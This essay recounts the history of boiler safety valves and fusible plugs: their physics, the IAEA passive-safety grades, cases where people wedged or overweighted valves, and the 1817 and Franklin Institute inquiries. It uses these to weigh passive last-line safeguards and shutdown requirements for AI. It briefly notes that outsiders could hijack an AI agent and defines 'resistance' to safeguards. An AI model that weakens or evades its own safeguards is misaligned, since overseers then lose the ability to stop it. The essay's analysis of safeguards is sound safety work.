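# Boiler safety valves as a model for AI safety, and the limits of the model

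## Boilers, safety valves and what makes a safeguard passive

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire or other heat source turns water into steam under pressure. Boilers drove the factories, steamboats and railways of the nineteenth century, and their explosions killed thousands of people. Such explosions are now very rare, and lawyers, security specialists and policy analysts who write about artificial intelligence (AI) cite the improvement as a precedent for making AI safe. The best-known boiler safeguard is the safety valve, which a weight or spring holds shut until the steam pressure exceeds a set value. Much of the valve's appeal as a model is that it needs no operator, power supply or instructions at the moment it acts.

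### Steam under pressure

Steam is useful because it takes up far more room than the water it came from. The National Board, the organisation of American boiler inspectors, puts the expansion at about 1,600 to 1. Steam in a closed vessel presses on the walls, and an engine uses that pressure to drive a piston. The force on the piston equals the pressure times the piston's area. At 110 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, a piston ten inches across receives a force of more than 8,600 pounds. Doubling the pressure doubles the force, so owners had a standing reason to run their boilers at higher pressure. Hult points out in *The Dangerous Steam Engine* that much of the world's electricity still comes from steam-driven turbines, and that uncontrolled heating can burst the vessel that supplies the steam.

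Most of the danger comes from the hot water. Water boils at 212°F in the open air, but pressure raises the boiling point, to about 344°F at 110 psi. A typical boiler of the period held a modest volume of steam above a large mass of water, all of it well above 212°F. As long as steam leaves gently, the water boils gently to replace it. If the shell tears, the pressure drops at once, leaving all the water above its boiling point, and part of it flashes into steam. Starting from 110 psi, about a seventh of the water flashes, so each cubic foot of hot water produces roughly 200 cubic feet of steam.

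The expanding steam also drives the remaining water against the metal around the opening, and the impact can turn a local tear into a complete rupture. In one American test, a cylindrical boiler withstood 300 psi undamaged, then broke into fragments when the testers suddenly opened a discharge valve at 235 psi.

*Steam*, a handbook from the boiler makers Babcock & Wilcox, quotes the engineer Robert Thurston's estimate that a cubic foot of water heated under 60 to 70 psi holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder. Thurston also calculated how high the stored energy could throw a boiler. The height was over three and a half miles for a plain cylinder at 100 psi, but only half to two-thirds of a mile for a locomotive boiler at 125 psi. These heights assume that all the energy goes into lifting the metal, so they aren't predictions of real flights. The plain cylinder's figure is much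 higher despite the lower pressure because it holds much more hot water for its weight. A pressure gauge alone therefore gives a poor idea of how bad a burst would be.

### The lever safety valve

The classic safety valve is a metal disc that covers a hole in the top of the boiler. Steam pushes up on the disc, and a horizontal lever, hinged at one end, presses down on it. A weight hangs from the lever's free end. Because the disc is close to the hinge and the weight is far from it, a small weight can hold back a large force, just as a child at the end of a seesaw can balance an adult near the middle.

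The valve is on the point of lifting when the turning effects about the hinge are equal:

**pressure × valve area × short arm = weight × long arm**

The short arm is the distance from the hinge to the valve, and the long arm is the distance from the hinge to the weight. *All About Engines* gives a simple example, a valve of 4 square inches that should open at 60 psi. Steam at that pressure pushes up on the valve with a force of 240 pounds, and if the long arm is ten times the short one, a weight of 24 pounds balances it. *Modern Steam Practice* does the same calculation for a larger valve, where 30 psi produces a force of 288.6 pounds on the disc and arms of 3.5 and 35 inches reduce the weight needed to 28.86 pounds.

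A valve 3 inches across has an area of 7.07 square inches. If the boiler should blow off at 110 psi, the steam pushes up on the valve with about 778 pounds of force at that pressure. Without a lever, the valve would need a 778-pound weight directly on top of it. With a lever whose short arm is 3 inches and long arm is 24, the weight required is 778 × 3 ÷ 24, or about 97 pounds.

If somebody slides the same weight out to 30 inches, the lifting pressure becomes 97 × 30 ÷ (7.07 × 3), or about 137 psi. Each inch of travel adds about 4.6 psi. Moving the weight takes a few seconds and no tools, so the valve was as easy to tamper with as it was to adjust.

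An exact calculation must include the weight of the disc and the lever, which also help to hold the valve shut. A textbook problem of 1891, which the University of South Florida's *Lever Safety Valve* reproduces, shows how much difference this makes. The valve has an area of 4 square inches, weighs 4 pounds, sits 3 inches from the hinge and should open at 120 psi. The lever weighs 6 pounds, and its centre of gravity is 7 inches from the hinge. The net upward force is 476 pounds, and its turning effect is 1,428 inch-pounds. The lever's weight counters 42 of those, which leaves 1,386 for a 50-pound weight hung 27.7 inches from the hinge. Ignoring the weight of the disc and lever would put the 50-pound weight at 28.8 inches, and the valve would not open until roughly 125 psi.

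The balance determines when the valve begins to open. The pressure then stops rising only if the opening is large enough to let steam out as fast as the fire makes it. If the hole is too small, the pressure keeps climbing while the valve blows, even if the weight is correct. Older valves also tended to open only a little at first and vented freely only when the boiler was well over its set pressure. The later "pop" valve fixed this with a wider rim around the disc. Once the valve lifts slightly, steam also pushes on the rim, which overcomes the spring and throws the valve fully open until the pressure has fallen some way below the set value. Some modern rules require this design. For power boilers that date from before July 1983, the Iowa Legislature's *Safety valves* (2025) prohibits weighted-lever valves and requires spring-loaded pop valves, at least one on every boiler and two or more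 on the larger ones.

The equation does not include the strength of the boiler. A valve that lifts at 110 psi protects a shell that can bear 200 psi, but not one that corrosion has weakened until it fails at 90 psi. Somebody has to know how much pressure the boiler can bear, choose a working pressure (the highest at which it may run) and set the valve to match.

### The fusible plug

A boiler can also fail at ordinary pressure if it runs short of water. The plate above the fire stays cool enough to keep its strength only because water on the other side carries the heat away, and steam does this far less well. If the water level falls and uncovers the plate, the metal heats up, softens and gives way under a load it could normally carry. Low water caused this kind of failure in 1995 on a Gettysburg Railroad steam locomotive in Pennsylvania, where the top of the firebox overheated until the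 supporting rods pulled through it. A safety valve gives no protection against such a failure, because it can happen without the pressure reaching the valve's setting.

The fusible plug responds to heat instead. It is a plug of low-melting metal, often a tin core in a threaded brass or bronze body, that screws into the plate most at risk. Tin melts at about 450°F, so the plug stays solid while water at 110 psi covers it and keeps it not far above 344°F. When the plate around it overheats, the core melts and steam rushes through the hole into the furnace. The noise warns the crew, and the steam may damp the fire. The plug works once, and then someone must replace it. Like the valve, it depends on a correct choice made in advance. Its metal must melt above the plate's normal temperature but below the temperature at which the plate loses its strength.

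### Passive, active, inherent and last-line

Engineers call such devices passive. A passive safeguard acts through physical law alone, without a decision, a signal or outside power. An active safeguard needs sensing, power, software or a human decision. A stoker who watches the pressure gauge and damps the fire is an active safeguard, and so is an electronic controller that cuts off the fuel. The most careful definitions of these terms come from the nuclear industry, where reactor designers had used "passive" and "inherently safe" loosely and sometimes in contradictory ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) convened meetings of specialists from 1988 to 1990 to agree on meanings, and published the result in 1991 as *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (IAEA-TECDOC-626). The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) still describes the 1991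 document as the most common reference for classifying passive components and systems.

According to the 1991 document, any device that moves from a normal state to a safety state needs something to start the change, a force to carry it out and a means of staying in the new state. A device is passive if it contains all three. The safety valve is clearly passive, because rising pressure starts the action and the steam lifts the disc and holds it open. The fusible plug is passive too, with heat in place of pressure.

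The IAEA divides passive devices into four grades, from A (the most self-contained) to D. The last column of the table below extends the scheme to boilers.

| Grade | What the grade allows | Nuclear example | Nearest boiler part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No outside signal or power, no moving parts, no moving fluid | Metal cladding around the fuel | The boiler shell |
| B | Moving fluid, but no moving mechanical parts | Cooling by natural circulation of water or air | Water that circulates through the boiler by its own heat |
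| C | Moving mechanical parts | Relief valves, check valves, rupture disks | The safety valve |
| D | An outside signal to start the action, which then runs on stored energy; no manual start | Control rods that drop by gravity after an automatic trip | A spring-closed fuel valve that a low-water switch releases |

The safety valve therefore belongs in grade C, where the document lists spring-loaded relief valves. The document does not mention fusible plugs. The most similar device it lists is the rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure and is also in grade C. Fusible plugs would probably go there too, although they could arguably go in B because they only melt.

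The first draft, from a meeting at Västerås in Sweden, defined passive devices as those with no moving parts, so it needed a footnote to admit safety valves and other exceptions. Some of the specialists were reluctant to call check valves passive because they doubted that such valves were reliable enough. The group eventually decided that the word should describe how a device works, not how well it works. The document therefore says repeatedly that passive does not mean reliable. A passive device avoids some causes of failure, such as a power cut or an inattentive operator, but it can still break, stick or be deliberately interfered with. The document also does not rank a grade A device above a grade C device that does the same job, and it acknowledges that active controls can do some jobs more precisely.

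A device is fail-safe only against particular kinds of failure, those that lead directly to a safe condition. A lever valve opens if its weight drops off, so it is fail-safe against that failure, but not against rust, which can fix the disc to its seat and keep the valve shut.

Inherent safety is a further category, in which the designer removes or reduces the hazard instead of adding a device to guard against it. A plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong in it. The IAEA uses the term only for hazards that the designer has eliminated altogether, and concludes that no practical power reactor as a whole can meet that standard. Chemical engineers also use it for hazards that have only been reduced. This looser definition suits boilers, because a boiler without any hot water or pressure would be useless. A boiler that makes the same amount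 of steam while holding less hot water is inherently safer, because less water can flash into steam if the metal gives way.

A last-line safeguard is the one that must work after all the earlier ones have failed. It can be passive or active, because the term refers to its position in the sequence and not to how it operates. On a steam engine, the stoker's attention was the first safeguard and the safety valve was the last. If the valve also failed, only the spare strength of the boiler shell remained.

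### Frontier models, AI agents and the boiler as precedent

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program performs well, and only slightly from rules that a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers have tried to define the category with numerical thresholds. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note on the bill, objects that as computing costs fell, models of that size would soon have cost too little to be covered. It cites a projection that the cost of training at this scale would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million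 by 2029.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions to finish a task. VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents* lists customer service, coding and data analysis as typical work. OpenClaw, an agent that spread quickly in January 2026, manages a user's email, calendar and messages. Nguyen recounts in *Assuring Intelligence* that users gave it full access to their systems, and within days researchers had found ways for outsiders to hijack it. Nguyen argues that AI is the first technology to combine statistical outputs, the independent pursuit of goals and a learning process that people cannot fully trace.

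People who use boilers as a model for AI safety make a claim about institutions, a claim about devices, or both. The institutional claim is more common in print. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* bases it on the American steamboat laws and concludes that AI needs specific technical rules, a central authority to enforce them, and control over how people use the technology as well as how they build it. Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) starts with the boiler explosion that destroyed the Grover Shoe Factory in Massachusetts in 1905. It says that companies of the time had called their steam machinery too complex for hasty regulation, and that the dangers became easy to understand only after the American Society of Mechanical Engineers demanded risk analysis and openness.

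flyingpenguin's *No Brakes, No Speed*, a security blog post, starts with the same factory and argues that no AI agent should run without an independent, renewable certificate for its containment and monitoring. The post maintains that inspection sped up the spread of steam power because buyers and insurers could trust boilers they had not built. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly credits insurers with speeding up and policing every transformative technology since steam.

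The claim about devices is more demanding. It holds that engineers can give an AI system a last-line safeguard that works like the valve, whatever the system and its operators are doing. Senate Bill 1047 went some way toward this by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. That would have been an active safeguard, because someone has to notice the trouble and give the order. A closer counterpart to the valve would have to respond to a measurable condition of the AI system itself, at a threshold its designers had set beforehand.

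## Valves and plugs before the causes were understood, 1680s to 1830

The lever safety valve was first used on a pressure cooker. In the early 1680s the French physicist Denis Papin was softening bones with steam in a "digester", a thick metal vessel with a clamped lid, and such vessels tended to burst. Farm Collector's *Some Steam Engine Prehistory* explains that Papin made an existing idea practical. Earlier relief valves were tapered plugs driven into a hole, and they came out at whatever pressure overcame their grip. Papin used a lever and a weight, which let him choose the pressure at which the valve opened. He later put the same valve on machines that raised water by steam.

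For most of the eighteenth century these valves were rarely needed. Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine and James Watt's more efficient successor drew most of their force from a vacuum. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the pressure on the other side pushed the piston into the vacuum. The boiler only had to supply steam at slightly above atmospheric pressure. Bartrip notes in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that boilers of the time rarely ran above 10 psi and seldom exploded. Some were instead crushed by the atmosphere when the pressure inside fell too low. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, the insurance engineer Marten describes designs with wooden shells, hooped like barrels, which builders proposed and probably made.

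Low-pressure boilers also tended to give warning. Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine* summarised the evidence that engineers gave in 1817 to a House of Commons committee on steamboat explosions. Bryan Donkin told the committee that few low-pressure boilers could hold even 10 psi without leaking badly at the joints. William Chapman, an engineer from Newcastle, said that boilers of the weaker shapes "owed their safety to their weakness", because they bent out of shape before they burst. George Dodd, who had charge of five steamboats, thought that each of the 1,500 rivets in his largest boiler acted partly as a safety valve. The leaks were a passive safeguard that nobody had designed, and they were unreliable. In November 1811 a low-pressure boiler exploded at the Wheal Abraham mine in Cornwall and scalded six men, three of whom died.

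### Watt's case against high pressure

Grace's Guide describes a 1761 experiment in which Watt made a miniature high-pressure engine by feeding steam from a small Papin digester into a syringe a third of an inch across. The steam pushed the piston directly, without a vacuum. Watt dropped the idea because he thought it dangerous to confine steam at such pressures, and he held that view for decades.

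Watt's objection was partly about the men who would run the engines. According to the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick, Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton wrote to a prospective customer that they had long known what "strong steam" could do, but that the risk was too great to leave to careless enginemen. Trevithick said the same letter claimed the high-pressure engine as Watt's invention and called Trevithick's patent worthless. Neither side was neutral, since Boulton and Watt sold low-pressure engines and Trevithick, the source for the letter, was their rival.

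Historians have often blamed Watt's patent, which ran from 1769 to 1800, for delaying high-pressure steam engines. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* rejects the charge, arguing that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually willing to license. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, argue that the widespread belief that these engines were too risky did more to delay them. If they are right, fear of explosions restrained the technology for a time.

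Soon after 1800, Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines that did without the condenser and let the steam drive the piston directly. At a trial watched by engineers in Shropshire in 1802, Trevithick's engine started at about 50 psi and climbed to 145. Evans's engines averaged 120 psi. Such engines were small for their power and needed no cold water for condensing, so they suited mines, locomotives and river boats. *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of the western steamboat, reports that the first low-pressure boats fared badly in the Mississippi's shallow, turbulent water and credits high-pressure engines with the steamboat's success there.

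High-pressure steam also seemed likely to save coal. John Taylor told the 1817 committee that the average Cornish engine raised about 20 million pounds of water one foot for each bushel of coal, and that high-pressure steam, well managed, raised 43 to 45 million. Other witnesses thought that the plain high-pressure engine saved little or nothing, and credited the gain to Arthur Woolf's engine, which used the same steam twice, first by its pressure and then by condensing it. Mine owners had reason to want the savings whichever explanation was right. Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher whose paper on steam engines appears in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), concludes that Watt could only slow the change. If his firm refused to build high-pressure engines, plenty of others would, many of them with less skill.

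### Greenwich, 1803

In September 1803 one of Trevithick's engines was pumping water from the site of a new tide mill at Greenwich. Its boiler was a cast-iron globe six feet across, with walls an inch to an inch and a half thick and the fire directly against the metal. On the 4th the boiler became red hot and burnt its joints, but the engine kept working. On the 8th the apprentice who minded it left to catch eels under the building, leaving a labourer in charge and the safety valve fastened shut.

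The labourer noticed that the engine was running much too fast and stopped it. Stopping a runaway engine was sensible, but the engine had been using up the steam. With the engine stopped, the valve shut and the fire still burning, the pressure could not fall. The boiler burst soon afterwards, killing three men at once. A fourth, Thomas Nailor, died of his scalds three days later. A piece of iron weighing about 560 pounds landed 125 yards away.

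Accounts differ over what held the valve down. *Trevithick boiler explosion East Greenwich* (2024), by a local historian, describes the boy wedging a piece of timber over the valve and bending it so that the valve could not rise. Trevithick, who inspected the wreck, wrote on 1 October that a spanner had fastened down the "steam-lever". A few lines later he described the boy returning to take the "trig", or wedge, off the valve. The boy's motive is also uncertain, but he was reportedly impatient to finish the job, and a shut valve would have kept all the steam for the pump.

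Trevithick had reason to stress the boy's carelessness, because he believed that Boulton and Watt were spreading a hostile version of the accident. *The Times* did tell its readers that Watt's engines could not explode in this way. In every version someone deliberately disabled the valve, but none establishes how much the overheating four days earlier had weakened the iron. *The Times* argued that engineers should build valves so that "common workmen cannot stop them at their pleasure".

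Trevithick resolved to fit two valves and never again to let the fire touch cast iron. He also added a steam gauge, a bent tube of mercury open at the far end. If a valve stuck, the steam would blow out the mercury and escape through the tube. Grace's Guide describes two further precautions on his engines, a locked safety valve and an early fusible plug. The plug was lead filling a hole, placed so that the water would uncover it before boiling away.

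He did all this without knowing why the boiler had burst. In the same letter he asked his friend Davies Giddy to calculate what pressure would break a sound casting an inch thick, and he finished by asking whether gas could have caused the explosion. He also reported that nobody had stopped using an engine because of the accident.

### Who held the valve shut, and what they gained

Resistance here means behaviour by a system, or by the people running it, that makes its safeguard less likely to work. A boiler cannot hold down its own valve, but the people around it often had reason to, and high-pressure engines made that reason stronger.

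Alexander Galloway, a London engineer, explained the difference between condensing and high-pressure engines to the 1817 committee. A condensing engine worked best at about 3.5 psi. Above that, the extra steam put more load on the condenser and its air pump, so the engine slowed and burned more coal, and the man in charge had nothing to gain by raising the pressure. On a high-pressure engine, each increase in pressure gave him more power, and he could reach the weight on the safety valve's lever.

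Henry Maudslay, who built the engine of the steamboat *Regent*, told the committee about a rival who swore he would beat her or blow up his boiler. The rival's engine, like the *Regent*'s, was low-pressure. He kept his steam as high as he could, and it repeatedly escaped through the safety valve. He lost and damaged his boiler. Maudslay thought that with a high-pressure engine the rival would either have won or blown himself up.

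Chapman described a man who sat on the safety valve of a high-pressure engine, saying he would "have a good start, and surprise them". The boiler burst, killing and injuring a considerable number of people.

The best-documented case involved the boiler's maker. A sugar refinery in Wellclose Square, London, had ordered a cast-iron boiler that would work at up to 45 psi and withstand 100. The refiner, a Frenchman named Constant, complained that it did not heat his sugar properly, and the maker set a day to prove that it could. Constant began at three in the morning but had given up by eight, because he was afraid to raise the pressure as far as he needed. The maker and his men persuaded him to light the fire again, then piled weight on the valve lever. When another Frenchman protested, they told him to mind his own business. The boiler exploded almost immediately and brought down the building.

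John Braithwaite, an engineer who examined the remains, heard from a survivor that the men had doubled the valve's setting from 45 to 90 psi and left the mercury gauge plugged, so neither of the boiler's two passive safeguards was working. Engineers now use the term "common-cause failure" for cases where one cause disables several safeguards that people had counted as independent. Here the men overrode the valve simply to get more heat out of the boiler, and the blocked gauge could not serve as a backup. The casting was also bad. The dome was less than an eighth of an inch thick at one point, and John Richter, a sugar refiner who had followed its construction, found it remarkable that it had stood at all.

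In other cases it is less clear who gained from overloading the valve. Seth Hunt, an American witness, described an Ohio steamboat whose engineer loaded the valve and then neglected the fire while all hands were hoisting the anchor. Bartrip reports that mill workers commonly put bricks on valves to raise the pressure, and quotes a factory inspector who in the late 1850s doubted whether one engineman in ten understood the pressure he was working at. The mill owner got more power from the same boiler, while the engineman beside it risked being hurt or killed if it burst. Some of the men who added bricks probably had little idea of that danger.

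### The committee of 1817

On Good Friday 1817, a steam packet burst its boiler just after leaving Norwich for Yarmouth, and the explosion led Parliament to take up boiler safety. *The “Norwich Explosion” of 1817* quotes the local newspaper's report of eight people killed instantly. The inquest a few days later covered nine deaths and returned a verdict of "Accidental Death", and by July the figure given in the House of Commons was eleven. Marten traces the parliamentary committee to the London explosion, which he dates to 1815, but the 8 May debate published by UK Parliament was about Norwich. In that debate, Charles Harvey, who asked for the inquiry, blamed the boiler, and two other members blamed the valve.

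Both were right. The boiler had begun as wrought iron, but after one end gave way somebody had replaced it with cast iron. It was meant to work at 40 psi, and the committee found that the safety valve was overloaded as well. Partington prints its recommendations for passenger steamboats in full:

- Owners should register every boat and have an engineer test the boiler and certify its strength.
- Builders should make boilers of wrought iron or copper.
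- Each boiler should have two safety valves, one of them out of the engineman's reach.
- The valves should open at no more than a third of the test pressure, and no more than a sixth of the boiler's calculated strength.
- Anyone who put extra weight on either valve should pay a penalty.

The fourth rule limited a valve's pressure setting according to the boiler's strength. A boiler that passed a test at 120 psi could have its valves set no higher than 40 psi. If its calculated strength was only 180 psi, the limit dropped to 30 psi. The penalty was written in the expectation that people would tamper with the valves.

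The engineers disagreed about how far beyond its working pressure a boiler should be able to hold. Josias Jessop would have tested a boiler at two or three times its working pressure, Andrew Vivian at ten or twelve times, and Woolf said he built his to stand fourteen to twenty times. Timothy Bramah warned that a severe test could weaken a boiler, so that one made for 100 psi and strained to 200 might afterwards break at 40.

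John Taylor had found that a boiler could pass the hydrostatic test, in which it is filled with cold water at high pressure, and still be unsafe. One of his boilers passed at 100 psi and normally ran at 40, then cracked at less than 20. He blamed uneven expansion as the metal heated, which a cold test could not reveal. The witnesses also disagreed about materials. Several, including Woolf and the Cornish engine inspector Thomas Lean, preferred cast iron because they could make it thicker. The majority preferred wrought iron because it usually tore, whereas cast iron burst into flying fragments, and the committee followed the majority.

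The committee had been reluctant to recommend any law. Its report opened with a warning against interfering in private business, and Vivian had brought a plea from three of the largest Cornish mines to leave high-pressure engines alone. Harvey nevertheless introduced a bill on 7 July and told the House that proper regulation could prevent every such accident. According to the UK Parliament record, the bill passed its second reading and committee the next day, but the House then put off further consideration for three months. This was a customary way of killing a bill, because the session would be over by then. One practical reason inspection came to nothing, according to Bartrip, is that the government had no engineers to do it. After 1839, a committee of the U.S. Congress still described British steamboats as under little legal restriction.

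Philadelphia reached a similar position in the same year. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts how a city council panel could not decide why boilers exploded but still recommended testing and two safety valves, one locked. The city referred the matter to the state legislature, which passed no law. Federal law did not require a locked valve until 1852.

### Why valves and plugs were not enough

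A lock kept the engineman from adding weight but also from checking that the valve still moved. Maudslay told the committee that the spindle could rust and stick from lack of use. He thought a valve left untouched for a week was no longer a safety valve. On a valve three inches across, 100 pounds of friction would raise the opening pressure by about 14 psi, even with the weight unchanged. Maudslay fitted a kind of bell-pull so that the engineman could lift the valve every hour. He doubted everyone would use it, since a man who wanted more pressure had no reason to free a sticking valve.

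Other witnesses proposed designs to avoid the problem. William Brunton recommended flat valves, because conical ones could jam in their seats when the two parts were at different temperatures. Chapman wanted the second valve under a perforated cover, so that passengers could see that nobody had fastened it. Alexander Nimmo, an engineer from Dublin, hung the weight beneath the valve and enclosed both in an iron case with a chain running out of the top. Anyone on board could pull the chain to open the valve and keep it moving freely, but could not use it to hold the valve shut.

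Even with a perfect lock, somebody had to choose the setting. If the owner chose the wrong weight, Galloway said, a calamity could follow just as if the second valve did not exist. Some engineers trusted the mercury tube more, which had no hinge to stick and no weight to move. Chapman's rule allowed about two and an eighth inches of tube for each psi, so a boiler working at 40 psi needed a column about seven feet tall. Taylor valued the tube because the mercury rose and fell while the boiler ran, and if it stopped moving, the tube was probably blocked. A safety valve gave no such sign that it was working between releases of steam. The tube still needed attention because the mercury could thicken as it oxidised, and the sugar refinery case showed that a tube could be as useless as an overloaded valve.

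Failures of fusible plugs were harder to notice, because an engineman could not see them from outside the boiler. Hard water leaves a mineral crust, called scale, on the inside of a boiler. Scale over the plug can hold back the steam even after the core has melted. Scale elsewhere can keep the water from cooling part of the plate, which then overheats while the plug stays cool. If the core is tin, years of heat can also turn part of it into an oxide that melts only at temperatures far above those that ruin the plate.

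Bartrip's figures for Britain show recorded explosions rising from 2 in the first decade of the nineteenth century to 12 in the 1810s, 13 in the 1820s and 42 in the 1830s. The early numbers are certainly too low, since they include only three deaths for the first decade and the Greenwich explosion alone killed four people. The number of boilers was also growing, and nobody counted the explosions that working valves prevented. The totals therefore show that valves and plugs did not put an end to explosions, but not how many more there would have been without them.

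Marten's records give a better idea of which explosions the devices failed to prevent. By 1866 he had collected 1,046 explosions from the whole century, including those on ships and locomotives, and could suggest a cause for 649. He attributed 137 of these, about a fifth, to excessive pressure, from valves that people had wedged or overweighted or from other carelessness. Another 114 came mainly from low water or scale, the kind of problem plugs were meant to guard against. The largest share, 389, came from worn or corroded metal, faulty construction or internal tubes too weak for their load.

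Marten admitted that many of the attributions were probably wrong, and giving each explosion one cause hides cases like Norwich, where a bad boiler and an overloaded valve combined. Still, tampering explains only some of the explosions. Marten thought boilers much more often weakened gradually until they burst at their ordinary working pressure, with the safety valve properly shut.

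## How the causes of explosions were found, 1830 to 1850

Marten could reach that view in 1866 because engineers and chemists had been studying explosions for more than thirty years. In the 1820s they still disagreed about what made a boiler explode. The damage often looked too severe for ordinary steam pressure to have caused, and a boiler that had worked well for months might burst moments after the boat left a landing. Many people therefore looked for something that could produce a sudden, much larger force.

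Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, describes the main proposed causes. One was hydrogen, which red-hot iron can release from water by taking up the oxygen. Witnesses sometimes reported a blue flame just before a boiler burst. In the "flash" theory, cold feedwater struck overheated plates, or mixed with overheated steam, and turned into high-pressure steam all at once. Some people blamed electricity, suggesting that lightning set off a gas explosion. Many others blamed a lack of water, which let the metal overheat and soften.

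In 1828 the American inventor Jacob Perkins, in *On the explosion of boilers of steam engines*, reported experiments in which steam formed too quickly for the safety valve to release it. If Perkins was right, even a valve in perfect order could fail to prevent an explosion. James Renwick, a professor at Columbia College in New York, thought that opening a valve could even cause one, because the drop in pressure would make the water foam up onto overheated metal and produce more steam than the valve could release. Alexander Dallas Bache, the Philadelphia physicist who ran the most important experiments, wrote in 1831 that opening the valve by hand "may be the very means of producing an explosion".

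William Redfield, an agent for steamboat owners, thought the answer was simply to build stronger boilers and hire qualified engineers.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

Manufacturers and craftsmen in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute in 1824 to promote the practical use of science. In 1827 it offered a silver medal for a way to make boilers safer, but nobody won it. Invention & Technology recounts that in 1830 the Institute appointed a committee of seventeen, which could not afford experiments and decided to send out questionnaires instead.

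The steamboat *Helen McGregor* had exploded at Memphis that February, leading Congress to ask the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, for a report on such accidents. Ingham's investigators got little help from steamboat owners. When he read about the committee in a newspaper, he offered to pay for experiments, and Bache drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500 in total. According to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), historians consider this funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

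Bache's group built a glass boiler 14 inches long and 8 across, and an iron one, three feet long and a foot across, inside a brick furnace. Thermometers measured the temperature of the water and the steam, and gauges showed how far the indicated water level differed from the true one. The group also burst boilers in an abandoned quarry outside the city. Walter Johnson, a chemist, led separate tests on the strength of boiler metals.

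According to the historian John Burke, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, the experiments disproved the hydrogen theory, which held that water split into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and then exploded. The theory also had a chemical problem, because iron that takes oxygen out of water holds on to it, so the hydrogen has nothing to burn with unless air gets in.

The experimenters also injected water into a boiler full of overheated steam. The flash theory predicted a sharp rise in pressure, but the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. By a rough calculation, a pound of steam 500°F hotter than the boiling point at 110 psi holds only enough extra heat to turn about a fifth of a pound of cold water into steam. As it gives up that heat, it cools and loses more than a third of its own pressure, so even with the new steam, the pressure ends up about a quarter lower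 than before.

Red-hot metal holds far more heat than steam does. Johnson plunged heated iron into water and found that nine pounds of red-hot metal, a little less than the weight of a square foot of quarter-inch plate, made about a pound of steam. Bernhardt reports that Johnson calculated a pressure of 906 psi for a typical boiler in which water had suddenly covered the hot metal again. The pressure could get that high only if steam formed much faster than the engine and valve carried it off, and engineers kept arguing about whether it did.

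Experimenters in a quarry made a boiler explode by raising the pressure gradually, although Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise could do this. A gradual rise could therefore explain a violent explosion without a hidden gas or a sudden burst of steam. Investigators could instead ask how much pressure the metal could bear and what might have weakened it.

The committee also found a fault in a passive safeguard against overheating. From 1823 the French government had required factory boilers to carry plates of fusible alloy, which covered holes in the boiler and worked much like fusible plugs. The experiments showed that steam pressure could squeeze some ingredients out of the alloy, which changed its melting point. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a metal tube, which let heat through but protected the alloy from the pressure.

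On a boat, such a plate could create a new danger even when it worked. Once it melted, all the steam escaped and the engine stopped, perhaps while the wind was driving the boat toward the shore. In 1831 Bache proposed combining the plate with a safety valve locked open. If the plate melted, steam would escape noisily through the valve. The captain could then unlock the valve, close it and use the remaining steam to reach a landing.

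Bernhardt argues that the programme's main purpose was to replace the ordinary safety valve with a device that responded to heat, and that earlier historians missed this. The inventor Cadwallader Evans later developed such a device, the "safety guard", with Bache's encouragement. But Bernhardt says that the guard apparently did not work well, and that explosions declined as boilers became stronger. The tests on metals were probably the more useful part of the research.

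### Stress in the shell

The stress in a cylindrical boiler shell, meaning the pull on each square inch of its metal, follows a short formula:

**stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness**

The stress in the boiler wall can be calculated by imagining the cylinder cut in half along its length. On every inch of length, the steam pushes the two halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter. Langlois and colleagues describe a typical western steamboat boiler as 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron. At 110 psi, the force is 4,620 pounds per inch of length. The two cut edges together have half a square inch of metal per inch of length to resist it, so the stress is 9,240 psi.

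The stress on a cut across the cylinder is half that, so a boiler is usually most likely to split along its lengthwise seams. Wrought-iron plate of the period broke at roughly 50,000 psi. Rivet holes removed some of the metal, and a seam with a single row of rivets had only a little more than half the plate's strength. If the seam breaks at 28,000 psi, the boiler bursts at 28,000 × 0.25 ÷ 21, or about 333 psi, which is three times the pressure in the example.

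Corrosion reduces the thickness, and the bursting pressure falls in proportion:

| Metal left along the seam | Stress at 110 psi | Bursting pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 inch | 9,240 psi | 333 psi |
| 3/16 inch | 12,320 psi | 250 psi |
| 1/8 inch | 18,480 psi | 167 psi |
| 1/16 inch | 36,960 psi | 83 psi |

With a sixteenth of an inch left, the boiler bursts at about 83 psi, while a valve set at 110 psi is still shut. That valve stops protecting the shell once only about a twelfth of an inch remains, a third of the original thickness. Real boilers rarely corrode so evenly. A narrow groove beside a seam can weaken a boiler enough to burst it, even if the rest of the plate is sound. In Marten's records, worn-out or corroded boilers account for 145 explosions, slightly more than excessive pressure does.

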